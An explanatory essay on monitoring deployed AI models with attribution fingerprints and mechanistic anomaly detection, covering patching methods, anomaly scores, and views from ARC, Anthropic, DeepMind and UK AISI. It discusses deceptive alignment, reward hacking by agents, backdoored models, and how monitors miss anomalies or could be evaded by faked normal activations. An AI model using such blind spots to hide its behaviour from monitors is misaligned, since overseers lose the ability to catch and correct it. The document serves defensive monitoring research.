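# Per-input attribution fingerprints as a way to monitor deployed AI models

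## What an attribution fingerprint is and how a monitor would use it

An attribution fingerprint is a list of numbers that estimates how much each internal part of an AI model contributed to the model's output on one input. A model can reach the same answer through different internal processes, so two inputs with matching answers may have different fingerprints. A monitor could store the fingerprints of inputs on which the model's developers trust it, compute a fingerprint for every new input in deployment, and flag those that look unlike any in the store. This is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, the search for outputs that a model produced in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built what they believed to be the first such detectors based on estimated contributions.

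### Measuring what each part of a model did

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network of units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position. The model's activations are the numbers these parts compute on a given input. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed by training.

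A component is any part of the model whose contribution someone can measure: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activation that a separate algorithm has picked out). At the end, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Each head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, so the logits are a sum with a term for each component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. These terms capture only direct effects. A head in layer 3 may matter mainly because a head in layer 20 uses its output, and the early head's own term misses this.

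Activation patching catches indirect effects. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second run uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts at that point in the network. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere. The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest.

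In symbols, the contribution of component c on input x is

diff( f(x), f(x | do(f_c(x) = h)) )

where f(x) is the model's ordinary output, the "do" term means "rerun the model with c's activation forced to the value h", and diff is some measure of change, such as the change in the gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".

The attribution depends heavily on the replacement value h. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend taking it from a second prompt carefully matched to the first, so that only one fact differs. A monitor can't easily do this, because a user's input comes without a matched prompt. It has to use a generic replacement, either zero or the component's average activation over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda call the average "slightly more principled", since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

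Even exact patching can misstate how much a component contributes. Some models contain backup heads that take over when the experimenter disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that contributed 10 units would seem to contribute 3. If two components are each sufficient alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues more generally that patching components one at a time can miss interactions between them, so a hypothesis may fit every single-component measurement and still mispredict what happens when two change together.

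Patching also takes one rerun per component, so a model with thousands of heads and neurons needs thousands of reruns. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the patching results together, with some error. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for every activation.

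Contributions are an attempt to measure what information a model uses, whereas activations alone show only what information is present. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, off the activations. But as Ferrando and colleagues point out, even a very accurate probe doesn't establish that the model relies on that property for its prediction.

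### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem in ARC's November 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will see over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay or that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only seems to stay. The predicted images may be identical in both cases. Christiano proposes collecting situations where the diamond really did stay, finding the "normal reason" for the model's prediction in those situations, and checking whether that reason still accounts for the output on each new input. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two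 frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation (light reflecting off one stable arrangement of atoms) no longer applies.

In the abstract, a function f assigns a number to each input, for instance how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. On a training set D, this number varies around its average E[f]. Given a new input x*, the monitor tries to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on D. It should raise an alarm if the model processes the input abnormally, even if the input looks innocuous, but not if the model processes a bizarre input in the normal way.

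ARC also lists less exotic cases, such as a character in a story who answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and be writing a character who lacks it, and the text is the same either way. Much of the interest comes from deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because good behaviour keeps it in use, then gives deliberately wrong answers once deployed. ARC hopes that different mechanisms drive the two behaviours even though both involve the same parts of the model.

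Fingerprints may not fully meet that hope, because a list of contributions can only show a change of mechanism that alters how much the listed components contribute. If the same heads push the output by the same amounts for a new reason, the fingerprint doesn't change. ARC wanted an explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of its weights, but said that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". A fingerprint is a much cruder substitute, but engineers can compute it today.

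A toy model with two pathways shows what the stand-in can and can't see. Let

y = g·a + (1 − g)·b

where a and b are the outputs of two components and g is a gate that decides which of them reaches the output. Set a = b = 3, and measure each contribution by replacing the component with zero.

| Gate g | a | b | Output y | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
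| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The output is 3 in both rows, but the fingerprint changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The contributions therefore show a switch that can't be detected from the output or from the activations of a and b, which are (3, 3) in both rows.

But the activation of g goes from 1 to 0, so a detector that only records activations would also detect the switch, and it would need less computation because it doesn't estimate any effects. The fingerprint entry for g doesn't reveal the switch, because a and b are equal. Changing g leaves y at 3, so g's measured contribution is zero in both rows. The choice of replacement also matters. If a and b equal 3 on every trusted input, their averages are also 3, and replacing either with its average changes nothing. The fingerprint would then be (0, 0) in both rows, and the monitor would miss the switch.

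### From a trusted set to a flag

Building the monitor starts with the trusted set, the inputs that define normal behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, stress that the defender must trust both the outputs on these inputs and the mechanisms that produce them, and they concede that such a set may be hard to obtain. Johnston and colleagues could construct one because they had trained the abnormal behaviour into their models. Their models answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" group, and use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a "Bob-like" name. The trusted set holds only Alice-like prompts, from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test uses the hardest quarter, with unseen names of both kinds.

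Next, the monitor computes a fingerprint for each trusted input. In one version of Johnston and colleagues' detector, each entry in the fingerprint estimates how much the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" would change if one attention head's output were replaced with its average. The entries for one layer form one vector.

Then comes a model of normal. A simple option is to record the average μ of the trusted fingerprints and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the spread of each entry and the tendency of entries to rise and fall together. The anomaly score of a live fingerprint x is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

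d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

When the entries vary independently, this reduces to finding how many standard deviations each entry lies from its average, squaring those numbers, adding them and taking the square root. Suppose the trusted fingerprints in a noisier version of the two-pathway model average (3.0, 0.2), and the entries vary independently with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. If a live input produces the fingerprint (0.1, 3.1), the first entry is 5.8 standard deviations below average and the second is 14.5 above, so d = √(5.8² + 14.5²) ≈ 15.6. An ordinary input with fingerprint (2.6, 0.3) is off by 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations, so d ≈ 0.9.

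The covariance matters when entries are correlated. Suppose that on trusted inputs b's contribution tends to rise when a's falls, with a correlation of −0.9. The fingerprint (2.6, 0.3) fits that pattern and still scores about 0.9. Each entry of (2.6, 0.1) is just as far from its average, but both contributions are below average, which breaks the pattern, so the fingerprint scores about 2.9.

A cruder score can be enough for a prototype. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a small auditing server that aims to catch answers a model drew from memory instead of from the documents it was given. The server uses a different internal signal, with one number per layer. It learns each layer's mean and standard deviation from 100 calibration inputs, and its anomaly score is the average absolute deviation across layers, measured in standard deviations. Applied to the two fingerprints above,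 this rule would give scores of about 10.2 and 0.65.

Both rules treat normal fingerprints as a single cloud around one average, which fails if the model has several legitimate mechanisms. Suppose half the trusted inputs use pathway a, with fingerprints near (3, 0), and half use pathway b, with fingerprints near (0, 3). The average is (1.5, 1.5). If a live input sets the gate to 0.5, the model blends the pathways and outputs 3. The input's fingerprint is then exactly the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero even though no trusted input behaved that way. The local outlier factor handles this case better. It compares the density of trusted points around the live point with the density around that point's nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the densities are similar, and a value well above 1 means the live point is isolated.

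The monitor also needs a threshold, a score above which it flags an input. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold to give a desired rate, such as 5%, on trusted data. If the two-entry fingerprints above follow a bell curve in each direction, the threshold for a 5% rate is a distance of about 2.45. Longer fingerprints need a higher threshold because squared distances grow with the number of entries. With around 244 entries, a typical normal input would score 15.6. The rate on trusted data predicts the rate on live traffic only to the extent that normal live inputs resemble the trusted ones.

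Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. With three anomalous inputs and four normal ones, there are twelve pairs. If the anomalous input scores higher in eleven of them, the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers can compute AUROC in tests with planted anomalies, but an operator monitoring a deployed model can't, because the calculation requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

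Results also depend on when the monitor has to decide. In online detection, it judges each input as it arrives, with only the trusted set for comparison. In offline detection, it receives a batch of unlabelled inputs and can compare them with one another. Offline detection should be easier, probably because, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, anomalous inputs often share a mechanism and so form their own cluster. Johnston and colleagues liken the offline setting to gradual improvement, where developers collect bad cases and reduce their frequency over time. The online setting matches the high-stakes problem of catching abnormal behaviour the first time it appears.

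Last, somebody has to decide what happens after a flag. The episode might be discarded or investigated more closely. Keenan and colleagues envision a monitor that uses little compute and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. For a model that turns against its operators, ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the offending input. ARC notes that this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can work out the right behaviour on the flagged input.

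### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

A flag means that a fingerprint lies far from the trusted ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an abnormal reason for an action "may be a sign of suspicious behavior".

An unusual fingerprint may equally be a sign of competence. ARC gives the example of a model whose training data contained no robberies. When a robber appears, the model devises a clever defence that keeps the diamond safe. Since no trusted case involved a defence, the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the post (paulfchristiano, 2022), Vaniver objected that the typical important case looks more like this one, where the AI acts for unusual reasons. ARC regards the problem as severe if the AI must act in novel ways. For catching deception,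 it may be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar and have people review it, which seems right as long as there are enough people.

Mundane changes can look unfamiliar too. In one of Johnston and colleagues' science question datasets, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector that learned what is normal from the easy questions could therefore flag nearly every hard one as unusual, whichever rule the model used to answer it.

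False negatives are more dangerous. A model can do harm through a familiar mechanism, for instance by recalling a dangerous fact the way it recalls any other, and then the fingerprint gives no warning. A bad mechanism that is already active in the trusted set also counts as normal. ARC expects some of this, since even careful selection may leave a small probability of tampering, and proposes a conservative test. The test uses a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for on the trusted data. A new output is suspect if at least one set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on that data fails to explain the output. This test also flags outputs that have rare but legitimate reasons.

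Keenan and colleagues measured how contaminating the trusted examples affects a detector of a different design, which scores how well those examples account for an output. They used an image classifier with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger, the AUROC of one variant of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878, and that of another from 0.984 to 0.931. The same amount of contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. The detector therefore gets worse when the trusted examples include the mechanism it is supposed to catch, and a developer who doesn't know of that mechanism can't easily screen it out.

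## The main views on monitoring mechanisms

People who want to look inside deployed models disagree about how much to rely on attribution. Some would monitor mechanisms on every input, some would read only the activations, and some would use attribution only on inputs already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute. Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet divide a network into mechanisms. If they are right, a fingerprint may not measure what it is supposed to. These views overlap. Keenan and colleagues, for example, argue for monitoring mechanisms, but sparingly.

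### Monitor the mechanism

The case for monitoring mechanisms starts with the need to catch failures that nobody has listed in advance. ARC describes a model that predicts the world honestly but suspects that it is inside a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. It predicts sensibly in ordinary conditions, but at a key moment it concludes that the simulators are likely to interfere, and its predictions change. Few developers would think to train a probe for this. ARC expects a good detector to flag the change anyway, for the same reasons that it should flag deceptive alignment. However, ARC admits that most failures of this kind are even more speculative than deceptive alignment.

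The operator also doesn't need to understand the mechanism. Keenan and colleagues consider it intractable to reverse-engineer a large model completely. A monitor only has to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, and interpretability researchers can then examine that one case.

ARC proposes a demanding test of whether monitoring mechanisms can work. A defender commits to a detection algorithm before an attacker chooses how to plant a backdoor in the model. If defenders reliably won, ARC would take that as meaningful evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart. ARC also wants tests on mechanisms that nobody planted. For example, a model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may answer "yes" because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true. Given many examples of answers based on the first proposition, a detector should pick out answers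 based on the second.

One objection is that a deceptive model may do everything for the same reason. If its goal is to make paperclips, its honesty in training and its lies in deployment both serve that goal, so a detector that checks for the usual reason would find it in both cases.

ARC proposes to detect when a model turns against its operators by explaining why its outputs vary. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about each case differ, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After the model turns against its operators, its answers vary because of its strategy. A method that explains this variation could distinguish the two situations even though the model's goal never changes. This seems right in principle, but a fingerprint would miss the change if the same attention heads carried beliefs in one situation and strategy in the other.

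ARC also sketches a way to avoid flagging good but novel behaviour, such as a clever defence against a robber. In its example, a camera and a pressure plate both monitor the diamond. If the defence works, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, that the diamond is safe. If the robber tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but for a different reason. A detector could therefore accept novel behaviour when the readings agree because the diamond is safe, and flag it when they agree for another reason. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it knows what form its explanations will take. Ordinary fingerprints don't contain this causal structure, so the fix doesn't work for them as they stand.

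### Read the activations instead

Activation-based detectors need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. In an eight-billion-parameter model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, a simple probe adds about 4,096 multiplications per token to the model's roughly eight billion. In published tests so far, detectors that read activations have matched or beaten component attribution, which gives little reason to spend the extra computation that attribution requires.

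*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is one example of current practice. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task by a route the developers didn't want, such as copying the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. On three common benchmarks for AI agents, the researchers found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three of the most capable open models. To look for an internal signal of it, they took two contrasting groups of simple synthetic code examples, averaged the model's activations over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in activation space. They checked what the direction represented by looking for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage they found described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test.

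Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. The probes run in real time, whereas the company considers a second language model too slow and expensive to judge everything. These results are good evidence that activations contain a usable signal for at least one serious failure, but they don't show whether attribution would have found more.

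A supporter of mechanism monitoring would point out that the next failure, unlike reward hacking, may be one that nobody has named yet. That is a reason to use anomaly detection in general, but the case for attribution requires a further argument, because an operator can also run anomaly detection on activations using the same Mahalanobis distance.

Attribution is useful for monitoring if it makes a signal easier for a detector to find, even though in a sense it adds no information to the activations. Once training has fixed the weights, the activations determine the gradients, and therefore each component's estimated contribution. Activations likewise add no information to the input text, since the text determines them, but nobody concludes from this that reading the text is enough.

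Suppose a change of mechanism moves one activation by five standard deviations, and the detector records 1,000 independent activations. On normal inputs, the squared distance from the average is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the 25 added by the change would be hard to detect. If attribution could narrow the record to the ten activations that affect the output, the normal squared distance would be about 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and an extra 25 would be obvious. This is probably the best reason to expect fingerprints to help, but it assumes that attribution is accurate enough to discard the right 990 activations and doesn't add as much noise as it removes.

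Activation-based detectors have a good record, but they do not outperform every kind of attribution. Keenan and colleagues use functional attribution, which perturbs the model's weights and measures whether the losses on trusted examples move together with the loss on the new output. In their language model tests, it beat all four activation-based detectors they tried. They also argue that an attacker can evade activation-based detectors by crafting inputs that produce harmful behaviour while the activations look normal.

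### Use attribution as a second check

Functional attribution needs repeated forward passes and gradient computations, so Keenan and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for detectors that need less compute. They suggest a two-stage arrangement in which the first monitor reads activations and has a low threshold, so it passes most real anomalies to the second stage, along with many normal inputs.

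A hypothetical example shows the appeal of checking inputs in two stages. Of a million inputs, 100 are anomalous. The first monitor, which uses little compute, catches 95 of them and also flags 10% of the normal inputs, so about 100,000 inputs go to a second check that uses more compute. If that check flags 90% of the anomalies and 1% of the normal inputs it receives, human reviewers get about 86 real anomalies and 1,000 false alarms. The second check runs on about a tenth of the traffic, and reviewers see about a hundredth of the inputs that the first monitor alone would have sent them.

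The 1% figure assumes that the second check is still good at recognising normal inputs after the first has selected the strangest ones. If the two methods make similar mistakes, the second might flag 20% of the normal inputs it receives, and reviewers would face 20,000 false alarms. Keenan and colleagues hope that their signal is largely independent of the activation-based one, but they leave measuring this to future work. Component fingerprints may be less independent, since they're computed from the same activations that the first monitor uses.

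The arrangement also can't catch the five anomalies the first monitor missed. Adding a second check reduces false alarms but never increases the number of anomalies caught. An attacker who can make activations look normal therefore only has to evade the first monitor. To catch such an attacker, an operator would have to run attribution alongside the first monitor on all inputs, or at least on a random sample of those it passed. Keenan and colleagues say the right arrangement depends on whether the operator can better tolerate missed anomalies or false alarms.

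### Wait for a better way to divide the network

The sceptical view takes its main premise from Sharkey and colleagues, who treat dividing a network into parts as an unsolved problem. Reverse engineering usually means splitting a system into simpler parts, working out what each does and checking the answer, but it isn't obvious how to split a neural network. Engineers designed the heads, layers and neurons, but training needn't give each of them a single job. Mechanisms may spread across many heads and share some of them.

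Learned features are the main alternative, but they have problems too. Sparse dictionary learning, the standard way to find them, imperfectly rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned list. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that it divides up the activations, which result from the network's computation, but doesn't directly divide up the computation itself. Other researchers have since tried to split the weights into simple subcomponents, but they too say that much remains to be done.

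How a model is divided into parts can determine whether a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose one attention head carries two mechanisms, which add 2 and 1 to the output on trusted inputs but 1 and 2 on a live input. A fingerprint with one entry per head records 3 in both cases, so it does not show the change.

Finer divisions can cause the opposite mistake. A small dictionary might have one feature for pets, while a larger one has separate features for dogs and cats. If the trusted inputs mention only dogs, a question about cats looks familiar under the small dictionary and anomalous under the large one. Both dictionaries are valid, but the developer hasn't decided what should count as the same mechanism.

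ARC's own remarks give this view some support. Even with a precise definition of "explanation", someone would have to find explanations for a real model's behaviour, and ARC wrote in 2022 that there was "a good chance" this wouldn't be possible.

Supporters of fingerprints can reply that a monitor only needs a division that gives normal and abnormal inputs different scores, whether or not it is the true one, and that tests can show whether a given division does this. This reply is fair for planted backdoors, where the experimenter knows which inputs are abnormal. It's weaker in deployment, where nobody has a list of the anomalies and a reviewer has to make sense of a flag on "head 14 in layer 20". Sharkey and colleagues present the division problem as something for researchers to work on, which doesn't by itself imply that monitoring should wait.

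### What institutions were doing in late 2026

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, Lindsey wrote, the team had moved substantially toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

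Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy white-box monitoring, meaning techniques that inspect a model's activations directly, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's position is therefore the closest to that of people who favor reading activations. The team also investigates incidents after the fact, asking what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of the context drove its decision. Questions about what drove a decision are causal, and an investigator with one transcript can use far more computation to answer them than a monitor on live traffic can.

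Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and other team members, described the team's pivot from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, takes a broader view of monitoring. Its *Technical primer* (December 2, 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include actions, outputs and anything else available, so it could include activations and fingerprints, and the definition favours neither. The primer cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

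According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent usually reviews another's actions and reasoning text. This is simpler than any method that looks inside the model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this kind of review possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. This trend supports looking inside models in general more than it supports any particular method.

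### Five questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can measure.

- How accurately do gradients estimate the effect of patching? An error that is the same on every input does little harm, because it shifts trusted and live fingerprints together. Errors that vary from input to input could swamp a real change. Small errors would favour monitoring mechanisms on all traffic. Large ones would favour using attribution sparingly, since exact patching may be affordable on a few flagged inputs, or waiting for better methods.
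- Do fingerprints detect anomalies that activations don't? This is probably the most important question. If the answer is no, operators should read the activations, however accurate or cheap attribution becomes. A clear yes would support monitoring the mechanism, and would also weaken the sceptical view, since it would show that an imperfect division of the network can still be useful.
- How many normal inputs would a monitor flag? A low rate on unfamiliar but harmless traffic would make it practical to fingerprint everything. If the rate is high, attribution might still work as a second check, provided its false alarms differ from those of the cheap monitor. If legitimate new behaviour sets off both, the sceptics have a point about not knowing what counts as a mechanism.
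- What does a fingerprint cost? At close to the price of a probe, there would be little reason to ration it. At several times the cost of running the model, only a second check or an investigation after an incident looks realistic.
- Can an attacker, or the model itself, fake a normal fingerprint? If contributions are harder to fake than activations, attribution could be worth having even if it does no better on ordinary anomalies, but it would have to run on inputs that the cheap monitor had passed. If the same attack defeats both, the cheaper detector wins.

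## Whether gradients measure the pathway accurately

Gradient estimates are usually close for the outputs of single neurons and often poor for whole layers. For attention heads, accuracy depends heavily on the task. The harm to a monitor depends on how consistent these errors are across inputs.

### A straight line through a curved function

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast substitute for patching components one by one. Let a be one component's activation on a live input, and let M(a) be the number the monitor tracks, such as the log-probability of the token the model chose. If δ is the replacement value minus a, the exact effect of patching is

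Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion writes the first term as

M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ·∇M(a) + terms in δ² and higher powers

Attribution patching drops the higher terms, which leaves the estimate

Δ̂ = δ·∇M(a)

The estimate follows the tangent at a instead of the curve, so it is exact if M is a straight line between a and a + δ. This holds in the two-pathway model y = g·a + (1 − g)·b from earlier, because y is linear in each of its three parts when the other two are held fixed. It generally doesn't hold in a language model, where a change to one activation passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the output.

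Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges. An edge from component i to a later component j is the part of j's input that i supplies. Its score is

(a′ᵢ − aᵢ)·∂M/∂hⱼ

where a′ᵢ is the replacement value for component i and hⱼ is the input to component j. The gradient is now taken at j's input, so the score covers only the influence that i has through j. This could help a monitor. If a head keeps the same total effect but starts to exert it through a different later head, its component score stays the same while its edge scores change. The price is a much longer fingerprint: GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, has 32,491 edges.

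### Replacement values for live inputs

In interpretability research, a′ usually comes from a contrasting prompt. A standard test uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The contrasting prompt swaps the two names. Researchers can generate such pairs from a template because they know which two answers the model is choosing between. But a user's request to tidy up a codebase has no obvious contrasting prompt. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a better estimator discussed below, leaves free-form text and inputs without a known contrast to future work.

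The generic replacements a monitor has to use instead seem to make the estimates less accurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared several replacements on Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model. The median error was 7.4% when the second prompt differed from the first by one random token. It was 16.1% with activations from an unrelated prompt and 18.3% with zeros. They didn't test the trusted-set average, the replacement a monitor would most likely use.

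Evidence from Google DeepMind is a little more encouraging. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, paired two unrelated snippets of text and found that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the important components than on carefully matched prompts. They guess that it would also work with averages or zeros in place of the second snippet's activations.

The choice of M also matters. The KL divergence from the unpatched output doesn't work, although a developer with no known right answer might choose it to measure how far patching moves the whole output distribution. As Syed and colleagues point out, the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so the unpatched model sits at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The fingerprint would be a list of zeros on every input. The log-probability of the chosen token avoids this problem.

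### Saturation, cancellation and backups

Saturation is the easiest error to show with numbers. Suppose M is the logistic function, M(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If the live activation is 5 and the replacement is −5, then δ = −10 and the exact effect is 0.0067 − 0.9933 = −0.987. The gradient at a = 5 is only 0.00665, so the estimate is −0.066, about a fifteenth of the exact effect. The estimate is too small because it applies the slope at a = 5 to the whole interval, although the function is much steeper in the middle.

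Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a to a + δ:

Δ = δ·∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

Multiplying the average gradient along the path by the change in input gives the exact change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and averaging over a few points often comes close. For example, if the path from 5 to −5 is split into four equal parts, the gradients at the midpoints (3.75, 1.25, −1.25 and −3.75) are 0.022, 0.173, 0.173 and 0.022. Multiplying their average by −10, the change in input, gives −0.978.

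That calculation moves one component and holds the others fixed. A popular variant, EAP-IG, moves all components along the path together, which takes far less computation. But as Zhang and Wang stress, it measures something different. Because everything else is changing too, each score mixes a connection's own effect with its interactions.

Gradients can also overestimate an effect. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attention head that multiplies a query by a key, where both depend on the same input X. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, their product is 20X², which is 180 at X = 3. Setting X to zero therefore changes the product by −180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, and multiplying it by the change in X, −3, gives an estimate of −360, twice the true effect.

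Cancellation is harder to spot. A component often affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If nonlinearity makes the gradient overstate the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = +0.01, a tenth of the true value. A slightly larger error would flip the sign.

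Backup components make even exact patching misleading, so a better approximation of it doesn't help. Edin and colleagues found a form of this problem inside the attention mechanism, where the softmax function turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions holding the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first score shifts all the weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

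The gradient agrees with exact patching here. If uⱼ is the raw score for position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then

∂M/∂uⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The only other position with any weight has the same g as the first position, so the sum for the first position is zero. In a monitor, this redundancy could make harmless inputs look strange. If a live input has the information at only one position, that position's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 even though the head outputs the same value.

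Edin and colleagues propose a remedy called GIM, which alters the backward pass so that the result approximates the effect of removing several scores together. GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of a standard benchmark. But in 12 of 13 comparisons, Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads. These results are compatible because GIM estimates a joint effect, and Zhang and Wang scored it against individual effects. A developer has to decide which kind of effect a fingerprint should record before judging its accuracy.

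### What the earlier tests found

Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact edge effects on one task, completing Python docstrings, in a model small enough to patch every edge. The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as attribution patching overestimating effects by about a factor of two. Although the estimates were poor measures of effect size, they were still useful for separating important edges from unimportant ones. Ranking edges by them recovered known circuits better than the leading method of the time on two of three tasks.

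Kramár and colleagues went further, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They focused on components that attribution patching wrongly scores as unimportant, and traced these misses to saturation in attention and to cancellation. Their improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each:

- For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key changes, and uses the gradient only from there on. This removed most of the misses among attention components in their main example.
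- For cancellation, it runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When a pass blocks the route of the indirect effect, the direct effect can no longer cancel against it.

They also showed how to bound the effects the method still misses. The researcher patches random subsets of the low-ranked components, then compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test then gives a bound such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining component has an effect above θ". The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, and it covers only the prompts tested, so a low bound on the trusted set doesn't apply to an unfamiliar live input.

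These results support fingerprints less strongly than they may seem to. Kramár and colleagues judged their method by how well it ranked components, assuming that a researcher would then measure the top ones exactly by patching. They present no evidence on whether the estimated magnitudes are right, and a fingerprint is made up of those magnitudes. The cancellation fix also discards signs, so a monitor that used it couldn't distinguish a head that pushes toward an answer from one that pushes away.

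Later results on larger pieces of a model were worse. Jafari and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects over 100 pairs of name prompts and found a correlation of 0.006 for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large. Their alternative, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backward through a network. Some of these rules treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, which removes much of the curvature. Relevance patching raised the correlation to 0.956 with about the same amount of computation, though gains for attention outputs were smaller. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models match brackets in code, also reports poor results with edge attribution patching. In early trials the method did not yield reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers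 went back to exact patching.

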